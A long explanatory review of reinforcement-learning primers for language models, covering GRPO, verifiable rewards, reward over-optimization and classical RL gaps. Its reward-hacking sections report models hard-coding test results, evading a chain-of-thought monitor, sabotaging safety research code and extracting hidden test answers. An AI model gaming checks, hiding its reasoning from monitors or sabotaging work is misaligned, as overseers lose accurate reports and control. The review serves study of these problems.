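DeepSeek's own supplement also supports this. The pretraining data came from ordinary web pages and e-books, but some pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and the base model had been trained on a good deal of step-by-step reasoning. DeepSeek describes RL as picking out and strengthening the best of what such a model can already produce. Of the five explainers, the university notes come closest to this view. They warn that RL may simply draw out abilities the model already has, and that GRPO's length bias may partly explain why answers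 get longer.

An existing habit can look like a sudden discovery. In a simple example, 2% of a model's answers include a check at first, and checked answers are right 40% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. If q is the share of checked answers, the policy gradient pushes towards checking with a strength of q(1 − q) × 0.2. This is 0.004 when q is 2% and 0.05 when q is 50%, about 13 times as strong. Checking therefore spreads slowly for a long time and then quickly, even though the model was already checking some answers at the start. If q were zero, the gradient would not push towards checking at all.

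RL probably made R1-Zero check its work far more often and at greater length, but the base model already did some checking. Tutorial writers who say RL created this behavior should report how often the model checked its work before the first update.

### Does a rising score show that the reward taught the skill?

In Raschka's chapter, a short GRPO run raises a small Qwen3 base model's score from 15% to 47% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Manning presents this as a sign that RL can unlock useful reasoning. The training problems don't overlap with the test, and the gain is far too large to be chance. But the checker accepts an answer only if it is correct and in the required box. A model that solves 45% of the problems but boxes only a third of its answers would score 15%, and teaching it only to box every answer would raise its score to 45%. We can't tell from the two scores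 how much of the Qwen3 model's gain came from learning to use the box.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Rulin Shao, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model already specialised in maths, with rewards that carried little or no information about correctness. One reward was randomly 0 or 1, regardless of the answer. Another rewarded the model for matching an answer known to be wrong.

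| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain from real ones. In theory they should produce none, because they push every answer up as often as down. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to PPO's clip. With ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.10 can rise only to 0.12, while a token at 0.90 has a limit of 1.08, which no probability can reach. The clip therefore limits increases for unlikely tokens but not for likely ones, so training drifts towards whatever the model already tends to do. When the team removed the clip's influence, random rewards no longer gave reliable gains.

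Qwen2.5-Math already often worked through problems by writing Python code, which it could not run, and these answers were right more often than its others. The share of answers that used code rose from 65% to over 90% with training, even when the rewards were spurious. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models did not have this useful tendency, and the rewards that worked for Qwen often failed to improve them or made them worse. The result covers one family of models on familiar tests, so it does not show that rewards are irrelevant to RLVR in general.

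Other researchers doubt parts of the explanation. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 question. It completed 54.6% of the questions word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, which strongly suggests that the test was in Qwen's pretraining data. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards steadily improved performance. In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) argue that several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, reported pre-RL scores lower than the same models achieve with a suitable prompt. On this view, some of the gain comes only from the model learning the test's format.

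These explanations can all be partly true, but none makes the curve better evidence. A Qwen2.5-Math model could gain 20 points on MATH-500 even if the reward taught it no mathematics. *RL from Verifiable Rewards*, Wolfe's essay and the PyTorch primer are of little help here because none of them includes a run with a meaningless reward for comparison.

TRL users can set up that comparison by writing a short reward function that returns 0 or 1 at random. With TRL's default of one update per batch, clipping has no effect, so the score should not change systematically. If it rises anyway, something is wrong with the evaluation or the code.

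### Does RL add reasoning ability?

PyTorch sums up the case for RL as "if you can judge it, you can learn it!" This leaves out that the model has to succeed sometimes before GRPO can make success more common, however good the judge is. Researchers therefore ask whether RL ever enables a model to do something it couldn't already do by luck.

Yue, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. For example, a base model might solve each of ten problems 10% of the time, and after RL solve six of them 90% of the time and the other four never. RL would raise the single-attempt score from 10% to 54%,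 but with 64 attempts the base model would solve 99.9% of the problems and the trained model 60%.

Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossing in several model families, and in programming and visual reasoning as well as maths. The trained models solved more problems at small k, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On the Minerva maths test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. In one comparison on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, both models solved 19, only the base model solved another four, and the trained model solved none that the base model had missed. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, extended the range of problems a model could solve.

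Scores at high values of k are less reliable because a model can guess the answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues checked some solutions to hard problems by hand and found valid reasoning among them, but they could not check them all. Wen, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted a problem as solved only if the reasoning was also correct. By that measure, a Qwen model trained with RL stayed ahead of its base model on recent AIME problems, even at 1,024 attempts. Another language model graded the reasoning, so this result depends on how accurate its grading was.

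Another reply is that the runs Yue and colleagues studied were too short or too narrow. In *ProRL*, Mingjie Liu, Diao, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for over 2,000 steps on maths, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The trained model solved some puzzles that the starting model had failed at every attempt. The clearest gains came on tasks where the starting model was weak, and on some maths tests the range of problems it could solve did not grow. The starting model had already learned from R1's answers, so it was not a plain base model.

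Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a cleaner test in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They invented functions that rearrange text, gave them meaningless names and taught a model each one separately. RL on combinations of two functions then let the model handle longer combinations it had never practised. Neither RL on single functions nor fine-tuning on correct examples of the two-function combinations did this. Combining known steps in a new way is a new ability, though a modest one. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) reports that, in small models trained on artificial problems, RL extended what the models could do only when the tasks were just beyond what pretraining had covered.

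By 2026, the two accounts learners are most likely to read had both settled on a middle position between the view that reinforcement learning creates new abilities and the view that it only draws out existing ones. In its revised preprint, DeepSeek says that the pretrained model has substantial potential for complex reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power unlock it. Lambert has likewise narrowed his claim that post-training only draws out existing abilities.

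Part of the disagreement is over definitions. A model that once succeeded in one attempt out of a thousand and now succeeds in nine out of ten has gained nothing by Yue and colleagues' measure, but the change matters a great deal to anyone who uses the model or worries about its misuse. The evidence supports a narrower claim than either side makes. Short RL runs on familiar maths mostly make existing successes more frequent, and longer or better-targeted training can add some new ones. Most of these experiments used small models, so they are a poor guide to what the largest training runs of 2026 can add.

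### Checking a tutorial's training curve

A learner can check most of the following in an afternoon, before copying a recipe.

- See what the vertical axis measures. If it is the training reward, format points may be part of it. With R1-Zero's equal weights, a model could earn half of the maximum without a single correct answer.
- Test the untrained model with the same prompt, length limit and answer checker, and record separately how many of its answers the checker could read. The starting point changes the story a great deal: R1-Zero began at 15.6% on AIME, but DeepSeek-V3, the conventionally trained model from the same base, scores 39.2%.
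- Compare the date of the test with the model's training data. DeepSeek-V3-Base's data runs to July 2024, so AIME 2024 could be in it. DeepSeek removed exact overlaps but concedes that its filter misses paraphrases. R1-Zero's 88.1% on CNMO 2024, which came after that date, makes memorisation an unlikely explanation for most of its ability.
- Work out the noise. At an accuracy of about 50%, one attempt at each of AIME's 30 questions has a standard error of 9 points, compared with about 2 points for MATH-500. A 5-point gain on a single AIME run means very little.
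- Look for changes during the run, such as a new length limit or a different mix of questions, and see whether the curve bends at the same step.
- Repeat the run with random rewards, and then with a model from outside the Qwen family.
- Sample 64 answers per question before and after training. If the trained model wins on one attempt but not on 64, it has become more reliable without solving a wider range of problems.

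If there is time for only one of these checks, the untrained model's score is the best choice, because measuring it needs no training run and an error in it can account for the curve's whole rise.

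## Do these primers prepare a reader to understand reward hacking?

Lambert's book gives a beginner a good introduction to reward hacking in RLHF, where a learned model supplies the reward. He writes much less about hacking in RLVR, where a program checks the answer, although several of the best-documented cases since 2025 come from coding tasks with this kind of checker. In one place he suggests that the problem hardly arises in RLVR, and one set of lecture notes claims that no model can game such a reward.

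### What chapter 14 teaches

Chapter 14 is seven pages long in the PDF of 11 September 2026. Lambert starts from the fact that nobody has a good reward function for a chatbot, so trainers use a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want. RLHF uses two proxies. The reward model's score stands in for the labellers' judgement, which stands in for what users will want. Goodhart's law describes the danger: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In a typical over-optimized run, the reward keeps rising while the answers improve at first and then get worse.

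Lambert distinguishes over-optimization from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training prompts but badly on new ones, by the same measure. An over-optimized model earns high scores on new prompts too, but those scores no longer indicate that users are better off. A learner who uses the same reward model to score responses to held-out prompts will therefore not detect over-optimization.

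Lambert lists symptoms from early chat models that include stock phrases, hedging, over-apologizing, flattery and refusing harmless requests. Llama 2 Chat, for example, declined to explain how to "kill" a Linux process. He argues that RLHF alone did not cause such refusals, because developers also chose the data guidelines and system prompts that set the balance between caution and helpfulness.

His measured example is an experiment that Anthropic published in 2022. The team split its preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a language model against only one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other. This test detects errors peculiar to one half of the data but not biases that both halves share, such as a preference for long answers.

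Lambert's discussion of misalignment takes up about one page, nearly all of it on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. His example is an April 2025 exchange in which a user said they felt like both a "god" and a "prophet" and GPT-4o replied, "That's incredibly powerful." He explains that preference data can reward support and confidence over accuracy. He does not discuss models that tamper with tests or hide what they are doing.

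The accompanying lecture explains the causes better. In *Lecture 9*, Lambert summarises OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and under RL this signal overpowered the main rewards. Offline benchmarks looked good, and users in a comparison test preferred the new model. Expert testers said it "felt off", but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have stopped the release. It withdrew the update three days after releasing it.

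### The experiment behind the curve

The rise and fall that Lambert sketches comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). People are too expensive to consult throughout a training run, so the researchers replaced them with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They used 90,000 of these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model. Because the gold model defined quality in this experiment, they could measure the true score at every point.

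They optimized in two ways, with PPO and with best-of-n sampling, where the proxy score decided which of n answers to keep. They measured how far each method had moved from the original model by d, the square root of the KL divergence, and found that two simple formulas fit the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − β·d)

RL: R(d) = d(α − β·log d)

Here α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimization lowers it. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the curve is easy to calculate by hand. The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

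| Answers to choose from (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.74 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 9.0 | 3.0 | 0.75 |

The answer with the highest proxy score out of 22,000 is about as good as the one with the highest proxy score out of six. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to n = 60,000. That is better evidence for the formula than a close fit to data they had already seen.

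In the RL formula, the gold score peaks where log d = α/β − 1. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at a KL divergence of 20 and a gold score of 1.8. If β falls by a sixth, to 0.33, the peak moves to a KL divergence of 55 and a gold score of 2.5. Larger proxies had a smaller β, while α stayed about the same across sizes, so a slightly better reward model allows much more training before quality drops. More preference data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

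Random error in the proxy cannot explain why the gold score falls. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus noise, and the two vary equally. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then only 1 point better than average in expectation. Half of the apparent gain is noise, but a higher score still predicts a better answer. For quality to fall, the proxy must err in a consistent direction. For example, if longer answers were always better in the preference data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping. Gao and colleagues attribute the slower-than-expected rise mainly to noise and the eventual fall mainly to errors on unfamiliar answers. Chapter 14 includes neither the formulas nor this distinction, although the lecture shows the curves.

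Two of Lambert's remarks in the chapter do not match these results. He writes that a higher KL penalty reduces over-optimization at a given KL distance. Gao and colleagues found that, at a given distance, a penalty raised the proxy score but left the gold score unchanged. The penalty kept the model from moving as far, much as stopping early would. They caution that this finding may depend on their settings. Lambert also lists bigger policy models among the remedies. Gao and colleagues compared models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one moved less far in the same number of steps, as Lambert suggests, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

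Because the gold model's labels defined quality, the experiment could not detect a mismatch between what labellers reward and what people need. Sycophancy is often a mismatch of this kind. Users in OpenAI's comparison test preferred the flattering model, so a gold score fitted to their ratings might have kept rising. Gao and colleagues also thought their GPT-3-era models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their formulas might not hold for models that could.

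### What later work added

DPO trains no separate reward model, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern for DPO and its relatives. In place of a gold score, the paper uses the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred to the dataset's own. Gao's RL formula fit these results with half the error of a plain quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

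Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their model, the gain in true reward can be at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread in the quality of answers, K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Whichever of the two terms in the brackets is smaller sets the limit. With p = 0.5 and 10,000 comparisons, the second term is about 9, so a KL budget above 9 adds risk without raising the ceiling. The logarithm also makes extra data a slow remedy. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons raises the ceiling by only 15%.

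Aouad and colleagues tested the relationship with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it fit their results closely. They used best-of-n and a similar reweighting of sampled answers, not a full RL run. In practice, the right amount of optimization depends on how much preference data the reward model was trained on, which chapter 14 does not mention.

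### Can a model hack a verifiable reward?

In chapter 7, Lambert says that most RLVR set-ups use no reward model "because the models are robust to over-optimization in these domains", meaning domains like maths and code. *RL from Verifiable Rewards*, the chapter of Yale lecture notes, makes a stronger claim: "There is no reward model to hack". Its summary adds that nobody can game the reward because the reward is a fact about the world.

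This is partly true. A checker that compares a number with the known answer has no learned preferences to exploit, which is why DeepSeek preferred one for R1-Zero. Its result doesn't depend on how long, confident or flattering the answer is. Wolfe words the claim well in *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, writing that verifiable rewards reduce the risk of reward hacking and are harder to game.

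But a checker tests only part of what its designers want. In Lambert's example of a coding reward, the model is asked to write a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number, and the function is tested on the inputs 0, 1 and 10. The "fact about the world" that this reward measures is whether those three tests pass, so a program that merely stores the three results would earn full reward even though it is wrong for almost every other input.

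Both primers contradict themselves on this. A later section of the Yale notes, on pitfalls, says that over-optimization can occur even with verifiable rewards, as when a correct final answer follows nonsensical reasoning. Lambert opens chapter 14 with models whose answers satisfy "our checker functions" but don't do what the trainers wanted, and says outright in the lecture that models now exploit graders, test harnesses and tools in RL on verifiable tasks. A reader who stops at chapter 7 will miss Lambert's later warnings. They will also read there that many teams dropped the KL penalty, partly because their rewards had become less prone to over-optimization, and may not realise that the lecture calls this penalty the main practical defence.

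Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two accounts. In one, RLVR is robust to checker errors, even with up to 20% noise, and any hacking comes from the base model. In the other, RLVR amplifies hacking, and can do so from even a trace of it in earlier training data. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the distinction between random and consistent errors, which also mattered for reward models.

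If a checker gives the wrong verdict on a random 20% of answers, correct answers get an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.2. The difference is 0.6 instead of 1, so training is slower but still favours correct answers. If the checker's only error is to always accept one kind of wrong answer, that exploit gets a reward of 1 every time. Honest attempts that succeed 40% of the time average only 0.4, so the policy gradient makes the exploit more common.

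| Share of answers that use the exploit | Average reward | Actually correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.401 | 40.0% |
| 50% | 0.70 | 20% |
| 90% | 0.94 | 4% |

The reward curve for this run would look like a success. The average error rate at the start is tiny, so a check of a hundred answers would probably find no errors. But R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers during training, and a run of that size would include about 5,000 that used the exploit even if its share never grew. Training cannot reinforce an exploit that the model never produces, which may explain why short runs on small models often look safe.

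*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that it can be impossible to tell, even from the complete record of a training run, how many accepted answers were correct. To find out, someone has to check a sample of the answers by other means. In the paper's small bandit experiments, corrections based on such audits reduced hacking and raised correctness.

Checkers that are too generous do more damage than checkers that are too strict. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), models with 4 billion parameters had to explain the decisions of executable rules, so the researchers could compute an exact reward for both the reasons and the decision. When they degraded the checker in seven ways, the harm from errors of the same size rose 2.3 times as steeply with generous checkers as with strict ones. The experiment covers one kind of task and one training recipe, so the exact figure may not apply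 to others.

Reward hacking can also happen without tampering. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models puzzles that ask for a general rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". Their checker only tested whether the output sorted the given trains correctly. Models trained with RLVR, including GPT-5 and Olmo 3, often passed by listing the trains one by one instead of giving a rule. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which had no RLVR training, did not do this. The two groups of models differ in other ways too, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that RLVR is the cause.

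### Hacking in coding tasks

The clearest evidence of reward hacking from a large developer is a 2025 study by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They trained a reasoning model on programming tasks and used tests to decide the reward. The model found two ways to earn the reward without the tests running properly. Both worked across many tasks, so fixing one faulty task would not have helped.

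The team then had GPT-4o look for hacking. It caught 95% of these hacks when it could read the model's reasoning as well as its actions, and 60% when it could read only the actions. The reasoning helped because the model often stated its plan openly. Next, the team made the monitor's verdict part of the reward. Mild pressure helped, but under strong pressure the model kept hacking and stopped mentioning it in its reasoning. A reader of chapter 14 has the concept needed to understand this result. Once the verdict counted towards the reward, it became another proxy, and the model learned to satisfy it.

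*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025) examines what else a model learns when it learns to hack. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about possible hacks, either through extra training documents or in the prompt. They then trained it with RL on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training that they knew could be hacked. The model learned to hack, and at about the same time it began to misbehave in tests unrelated to passing coding tasks. When asked to work on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary RLHF made it behave well in chat-like tests, but the misbehaviour persisted in tasks where it acted on its own.

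Telling the model in the training prompt that hacking was acceptable worked better. The model still hacked in more than 99% of cases, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. The formulas in the primers do not predict this drop, because the hacks earned the same reward under both prompts. The policy gradient shows which answers become more likely, but not how that change will affect behaviour in other situations, which depends on what the model had already learned to associate with cheating. The study shows that hacking can lead to broader misalignment, but not how often this happens in normal training, because the researchers picked tasks that could be hacked and told the model about the hacks.

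Hacking also makes it harder to measure what models can do. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up (METR, 2026). METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes extracted information about hidden tests or expected answers.

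| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour was the same in all three. METR considers none of the figures a robust measurement. It also points out that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. The test does not show what in the model's training led to the cheating. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

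METR found the openness of the cheating somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. If future models cheated much less, METR might become more worried, because the models could have learned to avoid detection. Baker and colleagues raised the same concern about training against a monitor. A safety learner needs to understand this concern to read such reports, but chapter 14 doesn't cover it.

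### What TRL and the classical primers add

Hugging Face's TRL documentation is more useful for practice than for theory. Its faulty reward functions are either too strict or too generous. A learner would probably notice that the format and correctness checks are too strict, because the reward stays low. With the overly generous counter example, the reward rises and nothing looks wrong.

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends finding such mistakes before training starts by fuzzing the checker, which means feeding it many odd inputs. The researchers planted realistic bugs in checkers for maths, code and tool calls, and simple search and RL methods found wrong answers that these checkers rewarded highly. They also advise examining the answers on which a lenient checker and a strict one disagree.

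Some teams instead add a learned judge to the checker. According to *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026), earlier work on instruction following used preference reward models or language models to check whether an answer fulfils the intent of a request. This closes some gaps but takes more memory and time. It also brings back a learned scorer and the problem Gao and colleagues measured.

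Classical primers make it clearer that people can get a hand-written reward wrong. Sutton and Barto advise rewarding a chess program only for winning, since one rewarded for taking pieces might learn to take pieces and still lose. In a later section on designing rewards, they warn that agents can find unexpected and even dangerous ways to obtain them. *Spinning Up*'s reading list includes *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper that named reward hacking as one of five research problems. A reader who starts with these sources is unlikely to believe that a reward is safe because a program computes it. Lambert encourages that belief by contrasting RLHF's soft reward with traditional reward functions "intended to fully capture the world dynamics".

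The classical primers have little else on the subject. Sutton and Barto's second edition and *Spinning Up* both predate Gao's experiment, RLVR and the coding studies, and neither explains how a reward model fitted to preferences fails when a policy is optimised hard against it. Chapter 14 with its lecture, followed by Gao's paper, is a better way to learn this.

A learner can repeat the gold-and-proxy design with checkers in TRL. The trainer accepts several reward functions with a weight for each, so the learner can train on a lenient checker and give a strict one a weight of zero, which logs its score without affecting training. For maths, the lenient checker could accept any answer that contains the correct number. If the model starts listing many numbers, the lenient score will rise while the strict one falls. If both scores rise, the model may not yet have learned to exploit the lenient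 checker. To see what happens when it does, the learner can raise the sampling temperature or mention the loophole in the prompt.

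## What do these primers leave out, and when does it matter?

Language-model primers skip most of the first half of a classical RL textbook. Someone who only wants to know how a model trains on single answers loses little. The gaps matter more when a model works through a task in several steps, as coding agents do, because each step changes the situation the model faces in the next.

### What a classical primer teaches

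Classical primers start by teaching how to calculate values and use them to choose actions. If a programmer knows exactly how the room in the thermostat example warms and cools, dynamic programming gives the values without running the heater. The programmer guesses a value for every temperature, then uses the Bellman equation to update each one in turn, repeating this until the values stop changing.

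Q-learning doesn't require that knowledge. It keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. The thermostat's 8.1 for heating at 66°F and 6.56 for leaving the heater off are values of this kind. After each step, the program updates its estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Suppose every estimate starts at 0, the learning rate α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. The first time the thermostat heats at 68°F, it gets a reward of 1, and the estimate for that action rises to 0.5. The next time it heats at 67°F, the reward is 0, but the room reaches 68°F, where the best estimate is now 0.5. The estimate for heating at 67°F rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. Over many steps, the estimates for colder temperatures also come to reflect the later reward. Methods that choose actions from estimates like these belong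 to temporal-difference (TD) control.

Q-learning is also off-policy, meaning it can learn the best behaviour from data produced by a different behaviour, such as switching a thermostat at random. The remaining classical topics concern what the learner doesn't know. Exploration means trying actions that don't look best yet. Planning means using a model of the environment to test actions before taking them. Partial observation means acting without seeing the whole state, like a thermostat that can't detect whether a window is open.

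### Which topics are missing?

The table compares the 11 September 2026 version of Lambert's book with Hugging Face's TRL pages and one explainer, Raschka's GRPO chapter as Manning outlines it. The second column shows where Sutton and Barto teach each topic.

| Topic | Sutton and Barto | Lambert's book | TRL pages | Raschka's chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bellman equations | Chapter 3 | A short passage in chapter 6 | No, though PPO fits a value network | No |
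| Dynamic programming | Chapter 4 | A historical mention | No | No |
| TD control and Q-learning | Chapter 6 | A historical mention; TD residuals for PPO | No | No |
| Exploration | Chapter 2 | A reason for loosening PPO's clip | Sampling and clip settings | Sampling several answers |
| Off-policy learning | Chapters 5, 7 and 11 | Corrections for slightly outdated answers | The same corrections, as settings | No |
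| Planning with a model | Chapter 8 | No section | No | No |
| Partial observation | Chapter 17 | One clause in chapter 10 | A Wordle example, without the concept | No |
| Discounting | Chapter 3 | Yes, with reasons for leaving it out | A PPO setting, off by default | No |

Lambert covers off-policy correction and discounting properly. He also explains TD residuals and GAE, but only as ways to judge actions a policy has already taken. He doesn't teach how to choose actions by comparing their values.

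In classical RL, data is "on-policy" only if the current version of the policy produced it. Lambert notes that researchers who train models on preferences use the term more loosely, to include answers from the checkpoint where training began. A learner who moves from his book to a classical one should expect the stricter meaning.

### Why the gaps do little harm for single answers

The bandit framing treats a whole answer as one action, so most of these topics either don't apply or reduce to simple averages. The Bellman equation adds the reward to the value of the next state, but here there is no next state. The value of a prompt is therefore the average reward of the model's answers to it, which GRPO estimates from a group of sampled answers. Dynamic programming has no sequence of states to work through, and Q-learning's update becomes a running average of rewards.

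Planning needs a model of how the environment responds, but it matters little when a language model has only one turn, because the only response is that each chosen token is added to the text. Partial observation also matters little in this setting, because the model has no way to find out what a question leaves out, even if it is something important such as what the user wants to achieve.

Discounting would do harm. With γ = 0.99 per token, the first token of a 500-token answer would get less than 1% of the final reward, even though it may have set the direction for the rest of the answer. Lambert argues more generally that because the reward is for the whole answer, there is no good reason to give the early tokens less credit.

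The neglect of exploration is harder to excuse. Even a slot machine player has to find out which machine pays, and Sutton and Barto's chapter on bandits is largely about this problem. Language-model primers can neglect it because pretraining already makes a model try sensible answers, but that works only as long as some of those answers succeed. Lambert brings up exploration mainly when he explains why some trainers loosen the clip to allow larger increases in the probability of unlikely tokens. This helps when an unlikely token has already appeared in a successful answer, but it does nothing for a token the model never samples.

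Value functions can also be useful within a single long answer if one treats each token as an action. An algorithm called VAPO trains a value network before RL starts and adapts GAE to the length of the answer. Lambert gives it one entry in a list of further reading, as evidence that value-based methods still have promise compared with GRPO.

### An agent that makes three tool calls

Suppose a model has to find out how much a customer spent last year by querying a company's database. It succeeds in half of its attempts overall. In one attempt, it makes three calls:

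1. It queries a table of price quotes, mistaking them for sales. From here, it would succeed only 20% of the time.
2. It lists the database's tables and notices one with invoices. Its chance of success rises to 90%.
3. It queries the invoices and gets the right total.

A value function that had learned these probabilities would credit each call with the change in probability it caused. GRPO uses only the final result. If four of the eight attempts in the group succeeded, the mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so this attempt has an advantage of +1.

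| Call | Chance of success before | Chance of success after | Credit from the value function | Credit from GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query the quotes | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.3 | +1 |
| List the tables | 0.2 | 0.9 | +0.7 | +1 |
| Query the invoices | 0.9 | 1.0 | +0.1 | +1 |

GRPO reinforces the mistake as strongly as the call that rescued the attempt. The difference in scale between the last two columns is unimportant because the learning rate can compensate for it, but the difference in sign in the first row means the two methods push the model in opposite directions.

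Having a value function does not guarantee the credits in the table. They are one-step TD residuals, which correspond to GAE with λ = 0. With λ = 0.95, the default that Lambert gives, and each call counted as one step, the first call's credit is

−0.3 + 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.95² × 0.1 = +0.46

so the mistake gets positive credit again. It stays negative only if λ is below about 0.41. But if each token counts as a step and 200 tokens separate the calls, the later gains shrink almost to nothing before they reach the first call, and the token that caused the drop keeps a credit of about −0.3. The same λ therefore has opposite effects depending on whether a step means a call or a token. A learner who has met GAE only as a line of code with a default value will probably not think to check.

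### GRPO is right on average

The table makes GRPO look worse than it is, because it shows one lucky attempt. Only 20% of the attempts that begin by querying the quotes succeed. The average credit for starting this way is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6, so over many attempts GRPO does make the mistake less likely. Without the division by the standard deviation, the average is −0.3, the same as the value function's credit.

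The main problem is noise. In this example, about seven attempts that begin with the mistake would be enough to distinguish an effect of −0.3 from noise, if the threshold is an effect twice its standard error. In a longer task, a single call might change the chance of success by only 0.02. Detecting that from final results alone would take about 2,500 attempts, and each would take longer to run. In practice, training pools evidence from similar calls in different tasks, so any one task can need fewer attempts, but the problem still grows with the length of the task.

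Without a value function, the training signal is noisy but right on average. A value function reduces the noise, but it assigns credit wrongly if its estimates are off. Classical primers discuss this trade-off at length.

### What else the agent needs

The value function gives the most credit to the second call, which changed nothing in the database but gave the model useful information. The bandit framing can't account for an action like this, because no later action follows that could use the information. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models*, a survey of RL for agents by Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), therefore describes the agent as a policy in a partially observable Markov decision process, where the true state is hidden and the agent has to act on what it has seen so far.

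An agent can also lose information it has already seen. Lambert warns that tool output quickly fills a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, so developers have to shorten or summarise that output. If they cut the list of tables, the model may have no record that the invoices exist. Cui and colleagues present memory as the remedy for partial observation, and describe systems that use RL to train a model in what to store and retrieve.

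Exploration also becomes harder. If a task requires three particular calls and the model makes each of them 10% of the time, one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. A group of 64 attempts would include a success only about 6% of the time, and a group of eight less than 1% of the time. Groups without a success provide no learning signal for GRPO.

Classical RL has rules for deciding when to try something unfamiliar. Cui and colleagues give one, the upper confidence bound, which they introduce as part of a planning method called Monte Carlo tree search:

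choose the action with the highest Q(s, a) + c · √( ln N(s) / N(s, a) )

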